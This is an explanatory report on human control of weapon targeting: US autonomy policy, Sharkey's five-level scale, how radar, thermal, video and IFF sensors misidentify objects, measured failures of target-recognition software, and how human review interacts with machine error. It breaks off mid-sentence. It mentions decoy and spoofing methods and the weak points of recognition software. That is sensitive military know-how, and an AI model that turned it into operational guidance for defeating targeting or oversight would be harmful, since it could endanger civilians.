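# Human control of weapon targeting and the errors each level of control allows

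## Levels of human control and kinds of targeting error

Armed forces divide the work of an attack between people and machines in several ways. A drone pilot may watch a video feed and steer the weapon onto a vehicle by hand. An intelligence analyst may approve or reject targets that a program has proposed. The crew of an air-defence battery may let the system fire on incoming missiles by itself while keeping the power to stop it. Some weapons launch with little more than a search area and a stored description of the target. Governments have discussed this last kind at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the dispute is about whether a person in the process would catch the machine's mistakes, and how many mistakes that person would add.

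Here, an engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. A wrong engagement is one against a person or object that was not a lawful and intended target.

### The steps of an attack

Somebody or something has to find an object, identify it, track it, select it for attack, engage it and assess the result. (American doctrine names a few of these steps differently, and soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain.)

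Finding means noticing that something is there. A lookout, a radar or a program that flags moving objects in a video can do it. Identifying means deciding what it is, such as a tank or a tractor, or a fighter or a herdsman with a rifle. A person looks at the picture, draws on what they know of the place and may ask another unit, while a program compares the sensor readings with patterns stored or learnt beforehand. Tracking means following the same object as it moves. Software does much of this work, but a tracker can switch from one car to another at a crossroads, so that the correct identification of the first car is wrongly applied to the second.

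The earlier steps establish facts, while selecting is the decision to use force on a particular object. It involves whether the law allows the attack, who is nearby and whether the target is worth attacking. A person can make the decision from scratch or approve one that software proposes. A program can also make it by rule, attacking whatever fits its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that makes the weapon treat something as a target. Engaging means releasing the weapon and guiding it to impact. Assessing means finding out what it hit, usually by comparing images from before and after the strike. A munition that explodes destroys its own camera, so assessment needs a second sensor, which is sometimes unavailable.

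Under the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, a machine may do most of the targeting work without the weapon counting as autonomous, provided an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

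### Three official categories and three loops

The directive has three categories, and all of them turn on selection. (The wording here is that of 2023; a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.)

A *semi-autonomous weapon* is one "intended to only engage" a single target or specific target group that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. How cohesive the group must be is disputed. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

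Outside the Pentagon, most people instead talk about a "loop", a decision cycle that runs from sensor to weapon and back. A person can be inside the loop, watching it, or absent from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy.

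American policy does not require a human in the loop, although the pairing, while useful, has encouraged the belief that it does. Shortly before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. It is not in the 2023 text either. The policy requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, what is "appropriate" can differ between weapons, settings, and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment in this sense does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

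A person "in the loop" may also have less control than the term suggests. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock onto a target only after launch. The operator picks the target, fires, and relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. If a bus drives into that field, the operator may have no way to call the missile back, whereas a person "on the loop" of an air-defence gun can at least try to switch it off. The loop terms rank weapons by who selects the target, but people often read them as ranking how much a person can still prevent.

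At the other end, the directive leaves out munitions that an operator guides by hand. A small drone that a pilot flies into its target by video therefore seems to fall outside all three categories, although such weapons can also hit the wrong person.

### Sharkey's scale

A finer scale comes from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it for the states then discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of such weapons, and the paper condenses his longer chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). He has five levels:

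1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program picks the target and starts the attack with no person involved.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal. It requires that the commander or operator know the context of the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice and react to changes since the planning stage, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. A fire-and-forget missile that nobody can recall fails the last requirement, even if a person chose its target carefully. Sharkey finds level 2 acceptable if the operator really deliberates about each target on the list, and he rejects levels 3, 4 and 5.

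Sharkey's reasons are psychological. People judge in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts the slow one. When people judge fast, they suppress doubt, invent a story to fit the fragments they have, accept suggestions readily and ignore missing evidence. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter until a glance around the scene shows that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey argues that fast judgment takes over when an operator is given one recommended target and a button marked "approve". The result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The short time for a veto at level 4 makes this bias worse, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

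Sharkey supports his rejection of level 3 with an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who approved or rejected a computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This is good evidence that human approval lets some bad recommendations through, but it doesn't show that approval stops none of them. Whether it stops enough depends on how many bad recommendations reach the operator. Sharkey also concedes that a ranked list at level 2 tempts people to take the top entry, which puts level 2 close to level 3 for anyone in a hurry. His line between acceptable and unacceptable control seems to depend on time and attention at least as much as on whether the human or the computer proposes the target.

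Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use the same scale for a different purpose. They want rules that would set the legally required level for each use of a weapon, depending on factors such as where and how it will operate. They also make a small but important change to level 4. In their version, a person supervises the weapon and can override its choices and abort the attack, but they don't specify how long the supervisor has to do so. Sharkey's definition restricts that time, which makes level 4 very unlikely to be judged favourably.

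Levels 1 to 3 can all count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because at each level a person decides which target to select, even if only by approving it. The Pentagon draws its main line between levels 3 and 4, while Sharkey draws his between levels 2 and 3. They therefore disagree about level 3, where software proposes targets for a person to approve.

### Four arrangements

Merging the two schemes into four arrangements makes errors easier to study. In the table, a *nomination* is a target that software proposes for a person to approve or reject. The *time to intervene* runs from a weapon's decision to engage to the last moment a person can stop it.

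| Arrangement | Who selects | Who fires | What a person can still prevent | Closest category and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target | A person, by eye, video or other sensors | A person; the machine may time the shot and guide the munition | Any attack until launch; after launch, only if the weapon has a working link and an abort command | Remotely operated or semi-autonomous; level 1 |
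| A person approves a nomination | Software proposes, a person decides | A person, or a weapon acting on the approval | Any nominated attack that the person recognises as wrong before approving it | Semi-autonomous; levels 2 and 3 |
| A person can stop the weapon | Software | The weapon | An engagement that the person recognises as wrong within the time to intervene; all later ones, by switching the weapon off | Operator-supervised autonomous; level 4 |
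| A person only sets limits beforehand | Software, within limits such as area, time and target profile | The weapon | Before activation, whatever the limits rule out; after activation, nothing | Autonomous without supervision; level 5 |

The powers listed in the fourth column are only as useful as the person's chance of noticing that something is wrong. These powers also apply only to attacks that should not happen. Reviewing the software's nominations does not help an officer find a rocket launcher that the software never nominated.

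### Why policy sets the level as well as hardware

The table's rows describe uses of weapons, so one weapon can belong to more than one row. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives two American examples.

The Altius 600 and 700 are drones from the defence company Anduril. Linked through the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group, and an Altius can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would put it in the third row. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final call to engage or abort once the drone has identified a potential target, which would put it in the second row. System design and operating procedure together thus reportedly keep a drone that could serve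 as an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Marketing copy and an executive's interview are weak evidence of how soldiers use the drone in the field, but the example still illustrates that a drone can be capable of more autonomy than its users allow.

The Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, but operators largely flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. They used less autonomy than the directive allows for semi-autonomous weapons, which may home in on a target that a person has already picked. This is a milder case than the Altius, because a Switchblade using its full guidance would still have been semi-autonomous.

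The directive's own wording makes room for this. A semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage. A drone with the ability and without the permission fits both descriptions, and it is the intended use that decides whether the Pentagon's special approval rules apply. An army can thus move a weapon from one row of the table to another with an order or a software setting, and an inspector who takes the drone apart will not learn which row it was in last week. (The restraint is not always a free choice. As Just Security also notes, such policies often follow from technical limits, among them the risk of hacking and of unforeseen interactions with the environment.)

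### The loop and its critics

All these schemes assume a single weapon and a single decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the June 2026 memorandum, disputes this. In Ukraine, a single strike by a first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software above them merges sensor feeds into a common picture, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. *Defining Autonomy* predicts that such software will soon select targets and decide when to strike without an operator. It argues that any agent able to select and engage targets by itself should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere.

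The objection there is to reading the directive with only drones in mind, since "select and engage" describes a function and could already apply to software. But the directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which might exempt a targeting program. The term "in the loop" has the same problem. Suppose a program sorts a thousand objects and sends ten to an officer, who approves each one for a drone to strike. The officer is in the loop by any of the usual definitions, but the program selected the ten objects, and nobody reviewed the other 990. Just Security adds that autonomy may come to lie mainly in the network connecting the weapons, and complains that people already use the terms interchangeably, confusing what a machine can do with what a military permits.

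Nobody in this debate argues strongly for the loop as a tool of analysis, but people still use it as shorthand. The Congressional Research Service uses it to tell legislators briefly who has the last decision before force, and even the CSIS critics write of moving people "onto the loop rather than in it". The term works well enough for that purpose, but finding where an error came from requires checking who did each separate step.

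### Wrong engagements, missed targets and inaccurate shots

People use "targeting error" for three different failures. A wrong engagement is an attack on something that should not have been attacked, even if the weapon works perfectly. A missed target is a real target that is not attacked because the sensor did not detect it, the software did not recognise it or a person rejected it. An inaccurate shot is aimed at a proper target but lands somewhere else. Both wrong engagements and inaccurate shots may kill bystanders, but they need different remedies. Better guidance or a smaller warhead can reduce the harm from inaccurate shots, but neither stops a crew from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

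The Department of Defense uses a related term, "unintended engagement", for force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It is broader than "wrong engagement" because it includes unacceptable collateral damage, but narrower in that, read literally, it excludes cases of mistaken identity. If a crew watches a group of farmers, mistakes them for fighters and kills them, the engagement is wrong even though the crew intended to target those people.

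Wrong engagements trade off against missed targets. For example, a weapon that never fires makes no wrong engagements but misses every target. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than never engaging. Any claim that a system makes few wrong engagements should therefore be accompanied by a figure for the targets it missed.

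### Errors per what?

An error rate also needs a denominator. In an invented example, a sensor covers 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The software recognises 90 of the 100, a *detection rate* of 90 per cent. It also labels 99 of the 9,900 other objects as targets, a *false alarm rate* of 1 per cent. An officer receives these 189 nominations and rejects 80 of the false ones and, by mistake, 5 of the real ones. That leaves 104 engagements, 19 of them wrong.

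The 19 wrong engagements amount to 0.19 per cent of objects seen, 10 per cent of nominations and 18 per cent of engagements. All three rates are correct, but none of them reflects the 15 of the 100 real targets that escaped.

The software's maker could truthfully advertise that the program labelled 98.9 per cent of objects correctly, even though more than half of its nominations were false. A program that never labelled anything as a target would have scored 99 per cent. If the sensor swept another 10,000 boulders and the software mistook none of them for a tank, the error rate per object would fall by half, but no one would be safer.

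An officer deciding how closely to check the next nomination needs to know what share of nominations are false. Someone asking how many strikes hit the wrong people needs the error rate per engagement. Of the three counts, only the rate per engagement can be used to compare all four arrangements, because a weapon that selects its own targets sends no nominations to anyone.

It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on the last step of the attack, when someone has to find out who or what each strike hit and be willing to record that it was the wrong target. If the attackers listed a dead farmer as a fighter and no one went back to check, his death is still recorded as a correct engagement.

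## How sensors and recognition software misidentify targets

An attack on the wrong target can start with the sensor. Every sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the strength of a radio echo or the heat of a surface, and a person or a program must infer from the measurement what the object is. Different objects can give almost the same reading. If the sensor did not record the difference between them, nobody can recover it from that reading later.

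### What each sensor measures

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance, the direction of the beam gives the bearing, and a shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the antenna. The strength of the echo depends on the object's size, shape, material and angle to the radar, so a small metal reflector can return as strong an echo as an aircraft. Two aircraft flying close together may also appear as one. An air-defence crew often has to identify an aircraft from little more than its height, speed and course, and an airliner can match a military aircraft in all three.

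Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can image the ground at night and through cloud by combining the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. A tank shows up as a cluster of bright spots with a shadow behind it, and the cluster changes shape with the viewing angle.

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which depends on how warm a surface is and how readily it radiates. Modern cameras can register differences of a few hundredths of a degree, so they are very good at finding people and engines against cold ground. They are much worse at telling warm objects apart. A farmer is as warm as a soldier, a rock that has been in the sun all day can stand out like an engine, and around dawn and dusk a parked tank may match the temperature of the soil and not show up in the image. Putting a heater inside an inflatable tank is a cheap way to imitate a real one.

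Video cameras measure reflected light, so they need clear air and either daylight or a lamp. They show shape, colour and movement in pictures that people are used to reading, but much of what makes someone a lawful target is not visible. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that the company SkyFall was testing software in Ukraine that singles out people, and that telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones by camera remained an unsolved problem. Vehicles are little easier to tell apart, since both armies in that war drive T-72 tanks.

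Passive receivers measure the frequency, pulse pattern and direction of radio emissions without transmitting anything themselves. These measurements can often identify the model of a radar from its pulses, or fix its position from several bearings. Passive receivers cannot detect anything that keeps radio silence. They locate a transmitter, which may be a decoy or a phone that someone else has recently started using.

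### How identification friend or foe works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) differs from the other sensors because it needs the target's cooperation. An interrogator, usually mounted beside a radar, transmits a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically answers on another frequency. If the interrogator finds the answer correct, its crew's display marks the aircraft as friendly. Military modes encrypt the exchange, so both ends need the current key. Civil aircraft answer a separate, unencrypted query with a code number and their altitude. An enemy with the right equipment can imitate that answer.

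Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can identify only friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the absence of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile. An aircraft that doesn't reply may belong to the enemy, but it may also be an airliner, which has no military key, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, an expired key or an antenna blocked by its own wing. A crew that treats a missing reply as proof of hostility can mistake a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment for an enemy, as has happened in several shootdowns. IFF helps even less on the ground, because hardly any vehicles and almost no people carry a transponder.

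### How much detail each task needs

An observer needs far less detail to see that something is there than to tell what it is. In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, measured the difference. He had observers look through image intensifiers at military targets and at patterns of dark and light bars, and worked out how fine a pattern they had to resolve for each task. He expressed this as the number of line pairs (one dark bar plus one light one) across the target's critical dimension, which for a vehicle is usually its height. A line pair takes two pixels on a digital screen.

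| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs across the target | Pixels, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of possible military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 |
| Orientation | How the object is lying or facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as truck or tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class, such as an M60 or an M48 tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 |

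These are the Johnson criteria, and each figure buys only a 50 per cent chance of success.

Suppose one pixel of a camera covers 10 centimetres at a range of one kilometre, and the target is a tank 2.3 metres high. In clear air, an observer has an even chance of detecting the tank at 11.5 kilometres, of recognising it as a tank at 2.9, and of identifying the model at 1.8. Between 2.9 and 11.5 kilometres, the observer will probably notice the object but probably be unable to tell whether it is a tank or a truck. A stronger lens increases all three distances in the same proportion, but it also narrows the view and may cut out context, such as a herd of goats next to a man with a rifle.

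The Johnson criteria are a rule of thumb for human eyes and old equipment. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a report from the US government's Sandia laboratories, found that they no longer reflect current research and that later models add weather, the content of the scene and the object's position in it. Haze and rain lower the contrast, so the same number of pixels gives less information. Clutter, meaning everything in view that isn't a target, can include objects that look like one. A decoy only has to match the real vehicle down to the smallest detail the sensor can resolve at a given range.

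Recognition software also has a limited range. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put the average range of target recognition in combat at one kilometre, up from 300 metres, with two kilometres possible in the best conditions. CSIS also says the software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided that developers keep updating it with new battlefield data as the enemy changes its methods.

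### From a score to a decision

Most recognition programs today are neural networks, which are trained on labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The network takes in the pixels of an object and produces one number for each class it has learnt, such as tank, truck and car. A standard formula rescales these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The program labels the object a target if its score for "tank" exceeds a threshold that a person chose beforehand. An object that scores 0.81 is labelled a target at a threshold of 0.80 but clutter at 0.85.

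The threshold sets both the detection rate among real targets and the false alarm rate among everything else. Lowering it raises both rates, so a commander who wants fewer false alarms from the same program has to raise the threshold and accept more missed targets. Only a better sensor or a better program can improve one rate without making the other worse.

How far an officer can trust a label depends on the program's precision, the share of labelled objects that really are targets. Precision depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the sensor looks at. In an illustrative example, a program with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent looks at 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 as targets, but it also wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other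 980 vehicles, or 49. Of the 68 labelled vehicles, 19 are targets, a precision of 28 per cent.

If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, the same program produces 475 right labels and 25 wrong ones, and its precision is 95 per cent. In general, with detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The next table adds two other threshold settings, with invented rates, to show both effects together.

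| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Targets missed, of 20 | Wrong labels, of 980 | Precision with 20 targets | Precision with 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 20% | 0 | 196 | 9% | 83% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 28% | 95% |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 74% | 99% |

When targets are rare, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. At the middle setting with 20 targets, perfect detection would raise precision from 28 to only 29 per cent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 44. The formula assumes that both rates are the same everywhere, but they probably vary, since a town full of lorries has more lookalikes than an empty plain, which makes the rare-target case even worse.

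People in the US military have applied the same reasoning in reverse to a war with China, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). They argue that if civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, nearly everything left in it is hostile, so software that can detect a ship but not identify it may be good enough. Emptying the area raises the base rate of hostile ships. This works only if the civilians have left, and it doesn't protect friendly ships in the same waters, which Manson also mentions as a worry.

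Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images, has produced many false alarms. Its early detections in Somalia, from 2017, were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives a later figure from Ukraine of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the software would produce a thousand false detections over 100 square kilometres. If the area also held 20 real targets and the software found them all, about 2 per cent of its detections would be correct.

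### Recent measurements

Armies and arms makers publish few test results for the software inside their weapons, so most of the open evidence comes from research programs and research images. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch defence research institute TNO tested general-purpose image models on 18 types of military vehicle, using about 50 publicly available photographs of each. On clear photographs, the best model named the right type 88.5 per cent of the time without any special training on the vehicles. The team then covered growing parts of the pictures with grey bars, or with simulated rain and snow. The accuracy of a mid-sized model, initially 81 per cent, fell by 22 percentage points when bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture and by 60 points when rain covered as much. Bars leave whole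 parts of a vehicle visible, such as a wheel or turret, while rain breaks up every part.

Retraining the final stage of one model on the vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 56 to 88 per cent, but the model then lost accuracy faster as snow covered the picture. Across all amounts of snow, van Woerden and colleagues' results average about 30 per cent before the retraining and about 32 per cent after it, so a buyer who saw only the results for clear pictures would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

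Results on real war footage are less consistent. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, also from TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran the same mid-sized model on 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The task was easier in one way, because the model only had to name a vehicle's function, such as personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the difference to video quality. Three videos are too few to establish a typical figure, but an average would have hidden the poor result on the third.

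In these tests somebody had already found the vehicle and cut it out of the picture. Finding it is harder, especially from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detection programs, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The programs only had to mark people and vehicles, and the best one reached an average precision of 29 per cent. This measure averages the precision over a range of thresholds and counts a find only if the box that the program draws overlaps well enough with the true outline, so it isn't the share of correct answers. Some of the low scores came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which matters little to a gunner. On a stricter version of the measure, all the programs without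 extra training scored at least 58 per cent for large, close-up people, but no program reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air.

"Small" meant an area below 32 by 32 pixels. A target near that limit can be more than twice as tall as Johnson's figures require for a human observer to identify it. The comparison is rough because the programs worked on frames of 640 by 640 pixels, but Johnson's figures are clearly no guide to what software can do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. Their result is the minimum an army can expect from a free downloaded program, and software trained on the right images should do better.

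The widest gap in the recent literature between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scenes comes from radar. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a standard benchmark for more than 25 years, and got 99 per cent of the test images right. Shaya also used *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in varied surroundings that was intended to replace MSTAR. On this newer data, the network named the right type 96.8 per cent of the time on scenes like those in its training data, but 22.8 per cent of the time on new scenes. Guessing would have given 2.5 per cent, so the network had learnt something about vehicles, but far less than its score on familiar scenes suggested. The official results for other networks on the same change of scene range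 from 13 to 34 per cent.

### Two older military figures

The best-known comparison between software and people is Bloomberg's 2024 report on Project Maven, which used Pentagon data. According to a 2026 article in Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified roughly 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent, with Maven falling below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Other accounts of the Bloomberg report refer to tanks instead of objects, and snow instead of bad weather. "Correct 60 per cent of the time" could also mean a detection rate, a precision or an accuracy over everything in view, and these can differ widely, as the 1,000 vehicles showed. The figures support the claim that Maven performed worse than the analysts at the time, and much worse in snow or poor visibility than in good conditions. They don't give a rate of wrong engagements, and they are too old to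 describe the software of late 2026.

Software has sometimes detected people whom human analysts missed or were slow to notice. *Point, click, destroy* describes how an American analyst, just before a drone strike, took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it marked the man in less than a second. Kraus mentions a raid in which the software picked out someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Both are anecdotes about detecting a person, which doesn't establish whether that person is a fighter.

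The second figure comes from an experimental US Air Force program to find missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. The program had learnt from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above. As Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson was describing an experiment, apparently from memory, although Air Force Times has since described the figure as accuracy "in real conditions". The experiment is a good illustration of a failure, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often such failures happen.

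### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

A network learns any feature that separates the classes in its training images, even one unrelated to the vehicles. Shaya showed this by blacking out the vehicle and most of its surroundings in each MSTAR image, leaving only a border of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders still identified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground must have differed in some way between vehicle classes, but the public records of how the images were collected contain no explanation.

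Background clues don't help in a new place and can mislead. In ATRNet-STAR, the background alone gave 76 per cent accuracy in the training scenes but 7 per cent in new ones. When Shaya trained a network on the vehicles with the background removed, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore misled the network, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost in new scenes. Most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps that the vehicles themselves look different on radar in other surroundings. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, with 17 per cent accuracy in new scenes.

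*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's models for analysing ordinary video had a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software was also poor at recognizing tanks in Ukraine that had lost their turrets.

The angle of view also matters. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested them at others, with the same number of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Simpson's program also failed after a large change in angle, in a test with a different sensor and different objects.

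Gaps in the training data produce a more treacherous error. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 types of vehicle had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network named only 9 per cent of the missing types correctly, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at that angle. It gave nine out of ten images of the missing vehicles the name of one of the other 30 types. Armies are likely to have gaps of this kind, because they collect pictures of what they want to hit. If a program has seen rocket launchers from above and buses only from the side, the same mechanism could turn a bus seen from above into a rocket launcher. (Shaya's vehicles were all civilian, so this is an extrapolation.)

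### Why the score may not give the error away

A recognition program can give a high score to a wrong label, and Simpson described his own program as "confidently wrong". The scores add up to 1 over the classes the program was trained to recognise, which usually do not include "none of these". If the classes are tank, truck and car, and the camera shows a combine harvester, the three scores must still add up to 1, and "tank" may well get 0.9. That score means that the picture fitted "tank" much better than "truck" or "car". It can be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has checked that labels with this score are right nine times in ten, and the check holds only for pictures like the ones used in it.

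A low score does sometimes warn that the software may be wrong. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a program for civilian traffic that declines to answer when its score is too low. It declined to classify 2.4 per cent of minivans on familiar footage and 25 per cent on footage unlike its training data, so the threshold caught much of the trouble with that class. The share for passenger cars rose only from 5.5 to 7.1 per cent, as it should have, since the program still recognised them almost as well as before. Shaya calls his network's errors on missing vehicles "confident" but reports no scores for them, so his experiment shows that the network gave wrong names but not how high it scored them.

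He proposes a check based on the angle from which an image was taken, which the radar operator always knows. The operator can compare it with the nearest angle at which the program has training images of each type of vehicle. If the gap is large, the image goes to a human analyst, whatever score the program gave it. The rule is easy to apply and would probably have caught the change of angle in Simpson's test. It doesn't help with a new landscape, because nobody has an equally simple measure of how much a landscape differs from those in the training images.

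## How machine errors and human checks combine

Sending a doubtful image to a human analyst, as Shaya proposes, prevents a wrong attack only if the analyst notices the label is wrong and can still stop the attack. Multiplying a few probabilities gives the value of this check in each of the four arrangements. The calculation starts with one object that is not a target, such as a bus in the area a weapon is searching.

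| Arrangement | Chance that the weapon engages the bus |
|---|---|
| A person picks the target | Chance that the person mistakes it for a target |
| A person approves a nomination | Chance that the software nominates it × chance that the person approves it |
| A person can stop the weapon | Chance that the weapon selects it × (1 − *w* × *d*) |
| A person only sets limits beforehand | Chance that the weapon selects it |

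In the third row, *w* is the chance that there is time to intervene, and *d* is the chance that an operator who has the time recognises the error. Stopping the attack requires both, so it goes ahead in all but *w* × *d* of cases. If the operator can recall a missile, the same bracket also applies to the first row. The last row applies only inside the limits, so a bus outside them is safe if the limits hold.

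Nuclear engineers use the same rule for reactor operators. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, put the chance that an operator fails at 1 − (1 − *Pc*) × (1 − *Pt*), where *Pc* is the chance of a mistake when there is enough time and *Pt* is the chance that time runs out. If *d* is 1 − *Pc* and *w* is 1 − *Pt*, this becomes 1 − *w* × *d*. The method, which they wrote for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, derives *Pt* from the full distributions of time available and time needed. Comparing only the averages would miss some failures, because a crew that has 20 seconds and usually needs 15 will sometimes need 25. The method also lists time pressure as a factor that makes mistakes more likely, so a crew with barely enough time probably has a lower *d* as well.

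### Four checks on the same 68 vehicles

In the earlier example, the program labelled 68 of 1,000 vehicles as targets, 19 correctly and 49 wrongly. The next table shows the results of applying different checks to those 68. The crews' rejection rates are invented.

| Check | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Wrong engagements | All engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
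| Careful reviewer must approve | 90% | 5% | 5 | 23 | 21% |
| Careful reviewer can stop the weapon, but has time in only half the cases | 45% | 2.5% | 27 | 45 | 59% |
| Hurried reviewer must approve | 20% | 1% | 39 | 58 | 68% |
| No check | 0% | 0% | 49 | 68 | 72% |

The hurried reviewer, who must approve each engagement (in the loop), lets through more wrong engagements than the careful reviewer, who can only veto them (on the loop) and is too late half the time.

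A reviewer makes the approved nominations more accurate only by rejecting a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. The software delivers 2.6 wrong labels for every right one. Someone who rejected half of all nominations at random would halve the number of wrong engagements, but 72 per cent of the remaining engagements would still be wrong. The careful reviewer approves 10 per cent of the wrong labels and 95 per cent of the right ones, which divides the ratio of wrong to right by 9.5. The hurried one approves 80 and 99 per cent, which divides it by about 1.2. A single approval rate, such as "officers approved 85 per cent of nominations", is therefore almost no guide to the quality of the check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive recommendations from software, separately measures how often they accept correct and incorrect advice that they had at first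 disagreed with.

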